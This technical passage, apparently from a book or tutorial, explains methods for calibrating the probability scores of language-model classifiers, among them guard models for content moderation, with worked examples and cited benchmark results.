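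Batch calibration distorts scores more when violations are rare. If 1% of messages break the rule, a perfectly calibrated classifier has a mean score of 0.01, and batch calibration turns a correct score of 0.10 into 0.92.

Even when the two answers are equally common, batch calibration tends to correct too little. Suppose half of the messages each have a 0.9 probability of breaking the rule, the other half have a 0.1 probability, and a lean towards yes adds 1 to every log-odds. The scores are then 0.96 and 0.23, with a mean of 0.60, and batch calibration subtracts only 0.39 from each log-odds instead of 1. Scores near 0 or 1 hardly move when the log-odds shift, so the mean reflects only part of the lean.

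Both methods add the same amount to every log-odds, so they can't make scores at both extremes less extreme. Gundem and colleagues show this limit by splitting the difference between the true log-odds and the model's log-odds into two terms. One is the same for every input and reflects the base rate the model assigns to each answer. The other depends on the input, and no constant shift can correct it. In their illustration, a classifier is right 30% of the time because it mostly ranks cases backwards. Moving its threshold raises accuracy to 50% at best, while a correction that can also multiply the log-odds by a negative slope reaches 80%. But finding the right slope requires labelled examples, which their method takes from the prompt.

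### Averaging over prompts and option orders

Averaging a yes/no score over both option orders largely cancels a lean towards the first option and requires no assumption about how common each answer is. It can also reduce overconfidence. If a classifier gives a message 0.99 in one order and 0.10 in the other, the average is 0.55, which fairly reflects how little the model's answer depends on the message. Averaging the log-odds instead gives 0.77, because it gives the more extreme score more weight.

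CAPE, a method from 2023, averages over option orders and prompt variants. *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested it on the MMLU exam questions. CAPE lowered the ECE of all four models in the main comparison, for example from 0.237 to 0.139 for Gemma 3 12B and from 0.129 to 0.093 for Llama 3 70B. In a follow-up on the same benchmark, *Unlocking the Pre-Trained Model as a Dual-Alignment Calibrator for Post-Trained LLMs* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026), it lowered the ECE of Gemma 3 27B but slightly raised that of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-14B. The gain may be smaller for yes/no questions, because they have only two possible option orders, while the four-option MMLU questions have many more.

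Averaging does not correct errors that the model repeats every time. Na (2026), in *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?*, had a content-safety model redo its reasoning and found that its verdict changed for 2.5% of texts and 7.8% of images. An average over such runs would still be close to 0 or 1 for nearly every case, whether or not the verdict was right.

*Guarding the Meaning* (2025) instead trains safety classifiers to be less sensitive to wording, again without labels. On BeaverTails, a benchmark of harmful and harmless replies, this cut the ECE of Llama Guard models by 35% to 40%. Granite Guardian models were already relatively well calibrated and stayed so. But with one version of the method, the average ECE across all the models was still 0.29, so making answers consistent was far from enough to calibrate them.

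### Borrowing a temperature from the base model

Temperature scaling divides the log-odds by a number T, called the temperature, which developers normally fit on labelled examples. Values above 1 make scores less extreme. Since base models are often better calibrated than the assistants built from them, the 2025 paper by Luo, Wang and colleagues proposes using the base model's scores in place of labels. For a yes/no question, with b as the base model's score and s_T as the tuned model's score after dividing its log-odds by T, the method picks the T that minimises

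−Σ [b log s_T + (1 − b) log(1 − s_T)]

This is the log loss with the base model's probability in place of the outcome. The sum includes only cases where both models choose the same answer, so the method is called disagreement-aware confidence alignment (DACA).

DACA leaves out messages on which the two models disagree because they can make T too large. Suppose the tuned model gives two messages a score of 0.98, while the base model gives the first 0.80 and the second 0.40. Fitting T on the first message alone gives 2.8, which lowers 0.98 to 0.80. Fitting on the second alone would push T to infinity, because dividing the log-odds by T can bring a score down toward 0.5 but never below it. Fitting on both gives a T of 9.6 and a score of 0.60. If the tuned model is more accurate than the base model, as is usual, it is right more than 60% of the time on such messages, so the new score is underconfident.

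On MMLU, DACA lowered the ECE of Gemma 3 12B from 0.237 to 0.086, compared with 0.097 for a temperature fitted on labels, which was at a disadvantage because each subject had few labelled examples. DACA also works across model families. A temperature obtained using Gemma 3 12B's base model cut GPT-4o's ECE on medical exam questions from 0.212 to 0.070, though this requires a service that reports token probabilities. When Qwen2.5-32B judged whether its own answers were right, in a yes/no test, DACA lowered its ECE from 0.310 to 0.052.

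A temperature fitted only on examples where the tuned model and the base model agree can be too low, because the tuned model is probably less accurate when they disagree. *SupportCal* (Luo, Lin and colleagues, 2026) puts disagreements back into the fit a few at a time and finds that the ECE is lowest with roughly half of them included. Its method gives each disagreement a weight between 0 and 1, which is higher when the tuned model's answer is also plausible according to the base model and some other base models.

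Dual-Align, the 2026 follow-up to DACA, instead uses the models' intermediate layers. When the two models' predictions diverge sharply at some layer, it sets the temperature partly so that the tuned model's certainty is spread over the later layers as it is in the base model. The table compares both successors' ECE with DACA's. MedMCQA and MathQA contain medical and mathematical multiple-choice questions, and the task in the last row is to classify tweets into three sentiments.

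| Successor and test | Uncorrected | DACA | Successor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dual-Align, MMLU, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.108 | 0.078 | 0.029 |
| Dual-Align, MMLU, Qwen2.5-14B | 0.167 | 0.051 | 0.024 |
| Dual-Align, MMLU, Gemma 3 27B | 0.238 | 0.168 | 0.052 |
| SupportCal, MedMCQA, 12 models | 0.319 | 0.067 | 0.051 |
| SupportCal, MathQA, 7 models | 0.264 | 0.078 | 0.057 |
| SupportCal, tweets, 6 models | not reported | 0.166 | 0.151 |

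The exam results are impressive, with Dual-Align coming within 0.001 of a temperature fitted on labels for Qwen2.5-14B. But the tweets are the closest of these tests to content moderation, and there an ECE of 0.15 remained even with the better method. Using a base model to correct scores is limited by how well calibrated the base model is, and the evidence that base models are well calibrated comes mostly from exam questions.

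*BaseCal* (Tan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses the base model's probability for the tuned model's reply as the confidence, instead of using a temperature. A faster version learns to convert the tuned model's final activations into those of the base model. Across five datasets, the ECE was on average 43% lower than with the best competing methods that need no labels. For a one-word answer, the slower version uses the base model's probability for that word, so unlike a temperature it can change which cases rank highest, which may improve or worsen the ranking.

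One could also reuse a temperature from another task, though Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* that a temperature fitted on one dataset often fails on others. Shen and colleagues' Thermometer (2024) instead trains a second model on labelled data from many tasks to predict a temperature for a new one.

### The 2024 study of guard models

Guard models are language models trained as yes/no classifiers to screen users' prompts and assistants' replies for harmful content. Their answers are usually "safe" and "unsafe". Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested nine guard models on 12 benchmarks in *On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*. The models were three generations of Llama Guard, two versions of Aegis Guard, WildGuard, MD-Judge and two classifiers from the HarmBench project. All nine could classify replies, and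 six could also classify prompts. The researchers took each score from the probabilities of the two answer tokens and calculated the ECE from the confidence in the chosen answer.

Average ECE ranged from 0.14 to 0.29 on prompts and from 0.11 to 0.28 on replies. Most models assigned over 90% confidence to most of their answers, although the Aegis models and MD-Judge were less extreme. Most errors were misses. The first Llama Guard missed 61% of the harmful prompts in one set and wrongly flagged 2% of the harmless ones.

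Calibration also varied with the type and source of the text. ECE ranged from 0.35 to 0.69 on jailbreak prompts, which try to get around a model's safety training, and from 0.12 to 0.31 on the replies to them. The first Llama Guard's ECE was 0.11 on replies by Llama 2 and 0.49 on replies by Solar. Liu and colleagues suggest that guard models trained on one model's replies handle other models' replies less well. But each group contained only 33 to 69 replies, so chance could explain part of the variation.

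They then tried three corrections. For temperature scaling, they fitted the temperature on XSTest, a set of 450 prompts, and applied it to everything else. For contextual calibration, they used a single space as the empty input. For batch calibration, they used each whole test set as the batch. The table shows the ECE averaged over models.

| Correction | Prompts, 6 models | Replies, 9 models |
|---|---|---|
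| None | 0.211 | 0.213 |
| Temperature from XSTest | 0.205 | 0.198 |
| Contextual calibration | 0.215 | 0.264 |
| Batch calibration | 0.257 | 0.214 |

On prompts, contextual calibration lowered the average ECE of five of the six models, but by at most 0.03. WildGuard's ECE rose from 0.144 to 0.241, which cancelled out those gains on average. Liu and colleagues nevertheless call the method "impressively effective" for prompts. On replies, it made seven of the nine models worse. The borrowed temperature was the only correction that helped on average for both prompts and replies, though only slightly.

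WildGuard's results on individual benchmarks show what went wrong.

| Benchmark | Harmful prompts | ECE, uncorrected | ECE, contextual | ECE, batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleSafetyTests | 100% | 0.044 | 0.002 | 0.252 |
| HarmBench | 100% | 0.063 | 0.001 | 0.306 |
| XSTest | 44% | 0.050 | 0.255 | 0.038 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 31% | 0.338 | 0.587 | 0.336 |
| ToxicChat | 13% | 0.198 | 0.390 | 0.238 |

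WildGuard gave a blank prompt a 99.5% probability of being safe, which is sensible. Contextual calibration treated this as a bias and added 5.3 to the log-odds of "unsafe" for every prompt, which raises a score of 0.01 to 0.67. The correction looks excellent on the two benchmarks where every prompt is harmful and terrible on the others. The results on jailbreak prompts fit the same explanation, since contextual calibration lowered the ECE of the five models that leaned towards "safe" on a blank prompt and raised the ECE of the one that leaned towards "unsafe".

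Batch calibration assumes an even mix of labels, and it did best where the mix was nearly even. It slightly improved WildGuard on XSTest, and it improved five of the six models on another set with 44% harmful prompts. It made all six worse on SimpleSafetyTests and ToxicChat, whose mixes are far from even. Liu and colleagues suspect that uneven mixes caused its failures.

### Newer guard models

Guard models have become better classifiers since then, but their calibration is still uneven. Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Reconstructed*, compared 13 of them on seven datasets. These are the averages for six of the models:

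| Guard model | ECE | Log loss |
|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-Guard 8B | 0.088 | 0.33 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 0.095 | 0.47 |
| WildGuard 7B | 0.109 | 0.48 |
| Granite Guardian 3.2 5B | 0.118 | 0.35 |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 0.127 | 1.69 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 0.138 | 0.48 |

Llama Guard 4 is worse calibrated than its predecessor. Its log loss is more than twice the 0.69 that a constant prediction of 0.5 would give, so it must be making some very confident mistakes. Qwen3Guard was the best at ranking harmful content above harmless content, but it has the highest ECE in the table. These figures can't be compared with the 2024 ones because the set-ups differ. On the OpenAI Moderation prompts, for example, Llama Guard 3 had an ECE of 0.139 in the earlier study and 0.071 in this one.

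Lek and colleagues' own model, LLaDA-Guard, estimates how likely the text would be if it were unsafe and how likely if it were safe, then converts the ratio into a probability. Like batch calibration, this conversion assumes that both labels are equally common. That may partly explain why its ECE was 0.151 on a set of harmless prompts with alarming words, compared with 0.075 for Llama Guard 3.

Some guard models also make an error that no single shift or temperature can remove, because its size depends on the prompt. When Lek and colleagues paired the same safe replies with unsafe prompts instead of safe ones, the share that Qwen3Guard classified as unsafe rose by 42 percentage points.

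### When these corrections help and when they do harm

Averaging over both option orders is the safest of these methods because it doesn't depend on the base rate, but it requires running the model twice for every message. Contextual and batch calibration are suitable only when the two answers are about equally common, and contextual calibration also requires that an empty input have no right answer. In moderation, fraud detection and medical screening, the two answers are usually not equally common, and in moderation an empty input also has a right answer. For such tasks, it is better not to correct a suspected bias toward one answer until there are labels to measure it.

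A temperature from the base model is worth trying when the scores are bunched near 0 and 1 and the base model, given the same prompt, assigns most of its probability to the two answers. Like any temperature, it can't correct a lean toward one answer, and it will make a classifier worse if the base model is underconfident.

Checking whether any of these methods has worked requires labels, but only a few are needed to do better than a correction fitted on another dataset. When Liu and colleagues fitted temperatures for the three Llama Guard models on just 100 labelled examples from one benchmark's training data, the average ECE on that benchmark's test prompts fell from 0.25 to 0.19. Temperatures fitted on XSTest, which has more than four times as many examples, lowered it only to 0.24.

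## Recalibrating on labelled examples

With labelled examples from the classifier's own task, we can recalibrate by fitting a function from raw scores to probabilities that best matches the known outcomes. We then don't have to guess the base rate or rely on another model's scores. The language model stays unchanged and the fit takes less than a second, so almost all of the work is in labelling the examples. The methods differ mainly in how flexible the function is, and more flexible functions need more labels.

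### Four standard methods

Temperature scaling divides the log-odds z of the raw score by its only parameter, the temperature T. With labelled examples, one chooses the T that gives the lowest log loss. For a question with several options, the method divides every option's logit by T before applying the softmax. Khan and Misri (2026), in *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon*, start from probabilities instead. They raise each one to the power 1/T and rescale the results to add up to 1, which is equivalent unless the probabilities are rounded. Theirs were rounded to four decimals, and nearly all the questions with 12 options had at least one option at exactly 0. The best temperature for these questions ranged from 2.25 to 4.20, depending on which tiny number replaced the 0.

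Platt scaling, which Platt devised in 1999 for an older kind of classifier, has two parameters:

new log-odds = a + b·z

This is the same regression that gives the calibration slope and intercept, but here its output replaces the score. Temperature scaling is the special case where a = 0 and b = 1/T. If b is positive, both methods keep the cases in their original order.

Histogram binning sorts the labelled cases by score, divides them into bins, and replaces every score in a bin with the bin's observed frequency. It has one parameter per bin and can follow a curve of any shape, but each frequency is estimated from few labels. With 30 labels in a bin and a true frequency of 0.40, the standard error is 0.09.

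Isotonic regression finds the non-decreasing step function with the lowest squared error. The usual algorithm, pool-adjacent-violators, sorts the cases by score and starts with each as its own block. It merges any two neighbouring blocks where the first has a higher average label than the second, and repeats this until the averages never fall. Suppose six messages, in order of score, have the labels 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 1. The third and fourth violate the order, so they merge, and the fitted probabilities are 0, 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1 and 1. The data determine the number of steps, so the method can have almost as many parameters as labels.

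There are also methods between these extremes. *Classifier Calibration at Scale* (2026) describes beta calibration, which generalises Platt scaling to three parameters:

new log-odds = c + a·log s − b·log(1 − s)

When a and b are equal, this is Platt scaling. When they differ, the correction can bend low scores more than high ones.

*CalArena* (2026), a large benchmark of recalibration methods on tabular data and images, found that smooth functions did better than binning. Splines, which are smooth curves made of short pieces, were among the best methods and did much better than histograms or isotonic regression. Binning methods ranked well by ECE with 15 bins, but they made the probabilities worse overall as measured by the Brier score.

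### The 1,000 messages recalibrated

The table shows the results of fitting these methods to the 1,000 example messages. We fit the temperature, the shift and Platt scaling by minimizing log loss. The shift adds an intercept and leaves the slope at 1.

| Correction | Top group | Middle group | Bottom group | Log loss | Brier score | ECE | Errors at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.486 | 0.148 | 0.130 | 220 |
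| Temperature (T = 1.55) | 0.87 | 0.57 | 0.13 | 0.447 | 0.141 | 0.139 | 220 |
| Shift (a = −1.49) | 0.81 | 0.25 | 0.01 | 0.389 | 0.129 | 0.067 | 180 |
| Platt (b = 0.73, a = −1.12) | 0.74 | 0.30 | 0.04 | 0.374 | 0.123 | 0.038 | 180 |
| Histogram or isotonic | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.02 | 0.367 | 0.121 | 0 | 180 |

Temperature scaling slightly lowers the log loss but does not improve the ECE. All three scores are too high, but dividing the log-odds by 1.55 lowers 0.95 and raises 0.05. The fitted temperature is therefore a compromise between improving the top group's scores and worsening the bottom group's. Temperature scaling never changes the decisions at a threshold of 0.5.

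A classifier with shifted scores needs an intercept. In this example, an intercept alone gives most of the improvement that Platt scaling does. The difference between temperature scaling and Platt scaling also matters at other thresholds. At a threshold of 0.8, where false positives are four times as bad as misses, the temperature-scaled system still flags the top group, for a loss of 450. Platt scaling lowers that group's probability to 0.74, below the threshold, which reduces the loss to 300.

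Because there are only three distinct scores, histogram binning and isotonic regression reproduce the observed frequencies exactly. Their ECE of 0 is therefore no evidence of how well they would perform on new messages.

Results on real models fit the same pattern. Ma, Schell and colleagues (2026), in *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence*, tested five open models on three sets of maths problems. With confidence measured as the average probability of the answer's tokens, isotonic regression gave a lower ECE than temperature scaling in all 15 combinations of model and problem set. They also asked each model whether its answer was true or false, and corrected the resulting score with isotonic regression or Platt scaling. Platt scaling was better in eight combinations, isotonic regression was better in six, and one was a tie. The two comparisons use different scores, but they suggest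 that much of isotonic regression's advantage over temperature scaling came from its ability to shift the scores.

Much research tests language models on multiple-choice exams, where the correct answer is about equally likely to be any letter and temperature scaling may be enough to calibrate the model. Platt scaling is a better default for yes/no questions about rare events, where one answer is much more common than the other.

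### A test on police crash reports

Rafe and Das recalibrated Jev's yes/no scores in their study of Texas police crash reports. The standard form leaves out much of what officers write in the narrative, such as whether a driver was using a phone or had a seizure. Running Jev on 195,857 narratives, with 16 yes/no questions and 11 of other types, cost about $30.

Three people with graduate training in transportation safety then read 400 of the narratives. They used the same written criteria as the model and did not see its scores. Two people working separately made almost every judgment, and 2,416 judgments were usable. The task took about 3.4 hours per person.

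Jev's scores were not extreme enough, the opposite of the usual overconfidence, with a calibration slope of 1.63. They were also too high on average, at 4.8% compared with a true rate of 2.7%. Both were true because most scores were low and should have been even lower. Recalibrating with the fitted slope and an intercept of −0.82 changes a score of 0.05 to 0.004, 0.50 to 0.31, and 0.95 to 0.98.

They tested the correction by fitting it on half of the narratives and measuring it on the other half, then swapping the halves, and repeated this over 50 random splits. With both Platt scaling and isotonic regression, ECE fell from 0.023 to 0.007 and the Brier score fell from 0.0045 to 0.0036. The slope on held-out narratives was 0.97 after Platt scaling and 0.77 after isotonic regression, so the isotonic probabilities were somewhat too extreme.

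This correction treated all 16 questions alike. Eleven of them had at least 20 positive labels, which the researchers considered enough to fit a separate Platt correction for each. Separate corrections reduced the median ECE on held-out narratives from 0.026 for the raw scores to 0.003, and ten of the eleven questions improved.

The exception was the question about vehicle defects, where ECE rose from 0.032 to 0.034. When Jev reported a defect it was right 96% of the time, but it found only 54% of the narratives that mentioned one. Positive cases with low scores strongly influence a logistic fit. With only 32 positives, the correction may have been unstable because it depended on which half a few of these cases fell into.

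Changing the thresholds did not make up for poor scores. For each question, the researchers chose the threshold with the best F1 on half of the narratives and tested it on the other half. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged cases that are positive) and recall. On the ten questions where the chosen threshold was stable, no F1 rose by as much as 0.05, and the median change was −0.01. F1 seemed to rise by 0.42 and 0.16 on two other questions, about seat belts and intentional acts, but these gains are unreliable because each question had only five positive labels.

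Two general-purpose models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-5.6 Sol, also stated probabilities for the same narratives.

| Model | F1 | ECE | Brier score | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev, raw | 0.908 | 0.023 | 0.0045 | 1.63 |
| Jev, Platt scaling | not reported | 0.007 | 0.0036 | 0.97 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.967 | 0.028 | 0.0025 | 2.55 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.885 | 0.003 | 0.0056 | 0.98 |

Among the uncorrected models, the order by ECE is the reverse of the order by Brier score. GPT-5.6 Sol was almost perfectly calibrated but found only 81% of the positives, while Claude Fable 5.1 found 98% and had the highest ECE. For anyone with labelled examples, Claude Fable 5.1 is the better starting point, because recalibration can correct its probabilities but can't make GPT-5.6 Sol better at separating positives from negatives. Even uncorrected, Claude Fable 5.1 had a better Brier score than the recalibrated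 Jev. The comparison with Jev is unequal, because the two general-purpose models could reason before answering and used more computation.

The recalibrated probabilities can be used to estimate how many crashes involved a factor that the forms missed. The forms record phone use as a factor in 732 injury and fatal crashes a year, and adding up the probabilities for the remaining crashes gives an estimated 1,334 more. When Jev found phone use that the form did not record, human readers agreed 90% of the time, but they agreed only 15% of the time for seat belts. The seat-belt estimate therefore isn't credible, even though the corrected scores were well calibrated overall.

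### Poor ranking and too few positives

Recalibration leaves confident mistakes mixed in with confident correct answers. Khan and Misri measured how confident Laya, the open decision model, was in the options it chose. On questions with 12 options, 184 answers had a confidence of at least 0.99, and 82% of them were right. Recalibration lowered their average confidence to 0.83, close to their actual accuracy, but didn't identify the 18% that were wrong. When Khan and Misri set a threshold meant to allow 10% errors overall, 15% of the accepted answers to the 12-option questions were wrong.

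Platt scaling can also fail when one outcome is rare, because the scores may then separate the two outcomes perfectly, which leaves the slope without a finite value, as in the calibration regression. The slope reached 79,820 in one of Khan and Misri's groups. Limiting the size of each step in the fitting algorithm prevented this and lowered the groups' average ECE from 0.139 to 0.078.

Another safeguard, described in *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026), is to replace the labels 1 and 0 with slightly softer targets:

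target for positives = (N₊ + 1)/(N₊ + 2)

target for negatives = 1/(N₋ + 2)

N₊ and N₋ are the numbers of positive and negative examples. With five positive examples, the target for each is 0.86 instead of 1, so an infinite slope no longer gives the lowest loss. With 500, the target is 0.998 and the change hardly matters.

Isotonic regression has a similar problem, because a block of cases with the same label gets a probability of exactly 0 or 1. In a group of 25 yes/no questions, this happened to every answer. A single mistake then makes the log loss infinite, and a system that acts on the probability will treat the answer as certain. Khan and Misri suggest limiting the output to between 0.02 and 0.98. These limits are unsuitable for rare events. If 1% of messages break the rule, the minimum of 0.02 is twice the true rate.

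### Corrections for groups and individual inputs

A single correction can also hide errors that go in opposite directions. Suppose a classifier gives a score of 0.60 to 1,000 English messages and 1,000 Turkish ones, and that 75% of the English messages and 45% of the Turkish ones break the rule. Overall, 60% of the messages break the rule, so the ECE is 0 and recalibrating on all of them together changes nothing. At a threshold of 0.5, the system flags every message and makes 250 + 550 = 800 errors. Correcting each language separately changes the scores to 0.75 for English and 0.45 for Turkish, so the system flags only the English messages and makes 250 + 450 = 700 errors.

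Khan and Misri grouped 1,065 questions by type and number of options. They found that Laya's confidence was 5 points too low on questions with three to five options and 22 points too high on those with 12. These errors partly cancelled when all the questions were pooled, so the overall ECE was 0.073, while the groups' ECEs averaged 0.143.

Fitting one temperature to all the questions raised the overall ECE to 0.173. The fitted temperature was 2.43, but the first group needed 0.75 and the second 4.20. With a separate temperature for each group, the average ECE of the groups was 0.078 over ten random splits. A language model wrote and labelled all the questions, and only 25 of them were yes/no, so the results may differ on other tasks.

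Setting a separate threshold for each group can work about as well as recalibrating. With a target of 10% errors, the system could accept only 7% of answers using one threshold on the raw confidence, 46% using one threshold on the recalibrated confidence, and 45% using a separate threshold for each group on the raw confidence. As with a single threshold, though, the search for thresholds has to start again whenever the costs change.

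There is no obvious place to stop dividing the data. Among questions with three to five options, Laya's confidence was 22 points too low on Japanese texts and 15 points too high on Arabic ones. Further division would reduce such errors but leave fewer labels for each fit. One compromise is to fit a single slope for all groups and a separate intercept for each. Another is to use the overall correction for small groups, as Rafe and Das did for questions with fewer than 20 positives.

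Corrections can also use other information about each input. In its simplest form, this is a Platt regression with extra terms:

new log-odds = a + b·z + c₁x₁ + c₂x₂ + …

The x values might be the length of a message, the number of user reports or the score of a second model. A separate intercept for a group is a special case where x is 1 for members of the group and 0 for everyone else. In the earlier example, where users reported offending messages three times as often as harmless ones, the regression coefficient for a report would be about 1.10 with enough data.

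Such a correction can improve the ranking, unlike a function of the score alone, because it adds information. It is a small new classifier that takes the language model's score as one of its inputs, so one should check its AUROC as well as its calibration. Jin and colleagues list more elaborate versions, such as small layers trained on top of an unchanged language model and separate models that predict confidence. Mbacke and colleagues' method of looking up similar past queries is another correction of this kind. General-purpose learning methods may be a poor choice for fitting the correction, since *CalArena* found that they did not work well for recalibration unless their design took the structure of the problem into account.

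### Labels in the prompt or in the correction

A few labelled examples can either go in the prompt, to show the model how to answer, or be used to correct its answer probabilities. Abbas, Zhou and colleagues (2024) compared the two uses in *Enhancing In-context Learning via Linear Probe Calibration*. They gave GPT-2-XL four examples in the prompt and had ten more available. Adding the ten to the prompt gave 69% accuracy on classifying film reviews as positive or negative, while using them to fit a linear correction of the answer probabilities gave 86%. On telling subjective sentences from objective ones, accuracy was 69% with the longer prompt and 73% with the correction.

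The correction also improved calibration in a larger model, GPT-J. ECE fell from 0.059 to 0.046 on film reviews and from 0.047 to 0.042 on a yes/no test of whether one sentence follows from another. Contextual calibration raised ECE to 0.197 and 0.083 on these tasks, but it did better than the fitted correction on a six-category task (0.111 compared with 0.161). Abbas and colleagues tuned the fitting procedure separately for each experiment, and both models are now very old. Current models probably make better use of examples in the prompt, so a team should test both options.

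Gundem and colleagues use the same labelled examples both in the prompt and to fit the correction. They leave some of the examples out of the prompt, have the model classify them with the rest as context, and fit a slope and an intercept for each category to the results. Because the fit could easily go wrong with so few labels, they add one penalty that keeps the correction close to the original scores and another that favours similar results when the examples in the prompt change.

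The largest gain came on film reviews with five grades, where the accuracy of Qwen2-7B rose from 25% to 44%. The fitted slopes were negative, so the correction reversed the model's ranking, which is the only way a Platt correction can greatly improve discrimination. When Rafe and Das swapped the option names in their earlier test, Jev's AUROC fell to 0.31, and a negative slope would turn that into 0.69. But a negative slope on a yes/no question is usually a sign of a confusing prompt, and clearer option names might restore the original AUROC of 0.89.

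### Venn–Abers calibration

Isotonic regression gives no warning when a probability rests on few labels. Venn–Abers calibration adds one by fitting the regression twice for each new case. It belongs to conformal prediction, a family of methods that derive guarantees from how a new case would fit among the labelled ones. The steps for a yes/no classifier are:

1. Add the new case to the labelled examples with the label "no", fit an isotonic regression, and read off the new case's probability, p₀.
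2. Change its label to "yes", fit again, and read off p₁.
3. If a single number is needed, combine the two as p = p₁/(1 − p₀ + p₁).

Suppose ten labelled messages have the same score as the new one, and seven of them break the rule. If their block doesn't need to be merged with others, p₀ is 7/11 = 0.64, p₁ is 8/11 = 0.73, and the combined probability is 0.67. If there are 300 such messages and 210 break the rule, p₀ and p₁ both round to 0.70. A wide gap between p₀ and p₁ therefore means there is little data near that score.

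The method also avoids the probabilities of exactly 0 or 1 that ordinary isotonic regression can give. If five labelled messages share the top score and all of them break the rule, isotonic regression gives that score a probability of 1. Venn–Abers calibration gives a p₀ of 5/6 and a p₁ of 1, which combine to 0.86, the same as the softened Platt target for five positives.

Of the two probabilities, the one that assumed the correct label is guaranteed to be perfectly calibrated. This holds for any classifier, provided that the labelled and new cases are exchangeable, meaning every order of the cases was equally likely. A change in the kind of messages that arrive would break this assumption. *Calibration of Natural Language Understanding Models with Venn--ABERS Predictors* (2022) stresses that the guarantee covers only calibration and requires reporting more than one probability. A single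 number that combines the two probabilities therefore has no exact guarantee, and the method can't make a poor ranking useful.

*Calibrated Large Language Models for Binary Question Answering* (Giovannotti and Gammerman, 2024) applied this correction to the "Yes" and "No" tokens of Llama 2 7B, using about 2,500 labelled questions about Wikipedia passages to fit it and 10,156 to test it. ECE was low for both token spellings tested and at almost any temperature, while AUROC stayed about the same.

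Temperature scaling was much more sensitive to the tokens' spelling and to how the score was computed. For tokens with a leading space, the best temperature was about 1.8 when the score was the probability of "Yes" among all tokens, and about 33 when it was computed from "Yes" and "No" alone. Without the leading space, no temperature calibrated the probability among all tokens. Giovannotti and Gammerman did not test Platt scaling or ordinary isotonic regression, so some of the advantage over temperature scaling may come from being able to shift the scores.

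### How many labels are enough

The number of examples with the rarer outcome matters more than the total. If all cases have the same score, the standard error of a fitted intercept is

√(1/N₊ + 1/N₋)

and it is larger when the scores vary. With five positives among 500 cases it is 0.45, so the 95% interval for the corrected odds extends from less than half to more than twice the estimate. With 20 positives among 2,000 cases, the odds could be off by a factor of about 1.6 in either direction, and with 100 among 10,000, by a factor of 1.2.

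When both outcomes are common, a small sample is much more informative. In the example, Platt scaling lowers the top group's score from 0.95 to 0.74. With 1,000 labels, the 95% interval for the new score is about 0.69 to 0.78. With 100 labels, it is about 0.57 to 0.86, which is imprecise but still excludes the raw score.

Khan and Misri found that reducing the average ECE by at least 35% took 10 labels per group with temperature scaling, 20 with Platt scaling, 40 with histogram binning and 80 with isotonic regression. Platt scaling overtook temperature scaling at 40 labels per group, and at 320 its average ECE was 0.046, compared with 0.078 for temperature scaling. Ma and colleagues similarly found that 50 labels gave a large improvement on maths problems.

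An accurate classifier can need more labels than a poor one. Ma and colleagues needed the fewest labels for their hardest problems, because a small random sample from the easier sets contained mostly confident correct answers and few errors to learn from. They suggest choosing more of the examples that the model gets wrong. Unless these examples are weighted down, the classifier would look less accurate than it is, and the correction would lower its confidence too far.

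As a rough guide, it is safer to fit only an intercept, or to use a correction shared with similar questions, when there are fewer than about 20 examples of the rarer outcome. Platt scaling is reasonable from about 20, and more flexible methods are worth testing against it once there are several hundred labels. At a base rate of 1%, finding 20 positives requires labelling about 2,000 random messages, or far fewer with weighted sampling of the high-scoring messages.

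## Supervised fine-tuning for the task

Supervised fine-tuning trains the model's weights on labelled examples of the task, so the classifier can learn distinctions that its original score misses. Recalibration can't do this, because it gives all messages with the same score the same probability. In the 1,000-message example, 200 messages have a score of 0.60, and the best recalibration gives them all 0.40. Suppose 100 of them are insults aimed at another user, of which 75 break the rule, and the other 100 are quoted insults, of which 5 break it. A model that learns the difference can give the first group 0.75 and the second 0.05. The AUROC then rises from 0.88 to 0.90, errors at a threshold of 0.5 fall from 180 to 130, and the Brier score falls to 0.096, compared with 0.121 for the best recalibration.

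### Training the answer tokens or a new head

The usual training loss is log loss. For each example, the program reads the logits where the answer should begin, calculates the probability of the correct answer and adjusts the weights to raise it. The same weights process every message, so training on a harmless quotation also lowers the scores of similar quotations, which is how the ranking improves. Log loss also penalises scores that are too high or too extreme on the training data, so calibration usually improves too at first.

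*Large Decision Models* (2026) applies the loss only to the logits of the allowed options. The main alternative is a classification head, which *Fine-Tuning Causal LLMs for Text Classification* (2025) compared with training the model to write the label. On patents with one label each, the heads did at least as well with no more than 25 million trained parameters. Training the model to write labels was competitive on patents with several labels, but required at least 100 million trained parameters. A new head normally starts with random weights, but *Sparsity May Be All You Need* (2025) copies the output weights of tokens such as "Yes" and "No" into it, so training starts from what the model can already do.

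Most developers now fine-tune with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes each large weight matrix and adds to it the product of two narrow trainable matrices. The product starts at zero, so training begins with the original model (*Improving LoRA with Variational Learning*, 2025). At rank 8, the two matrices added to a 4,096 × 4,096 weight matrix have about 66,000 parameters in total, compared with 16.8 million in the full matrix.

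### How fine-tuning makes a classifier overconfident

Even after the model classifies every training example correctly, further training can lower the loss by making its scores more extreme. The table shows an invented classifier that is equally confident in every answer and is right on all its training examples and 90% of held-out ones.

| Log-odds of the chosen answer | Confidence | Training log loss | Held-out log loss | Held-out accuracy | Held-out ECE |
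|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.31 | 0.41 | 90% | 0.17 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.13 | 0.33 | 90% | 0.02 |
| 4 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.42 | 90% | 0.08 |
| 6 | 0.998 | 0.002 | 0.60 | 90% | 0.10 |

The training loss falls from row to row, but the held-out loss is lowest in the second row and then rises, because the 10% of answers that are wrong add more and more to it. This problem doesn't show up in accuracy, but on held-out data the log loss rises and the calibration slope drops below 1.

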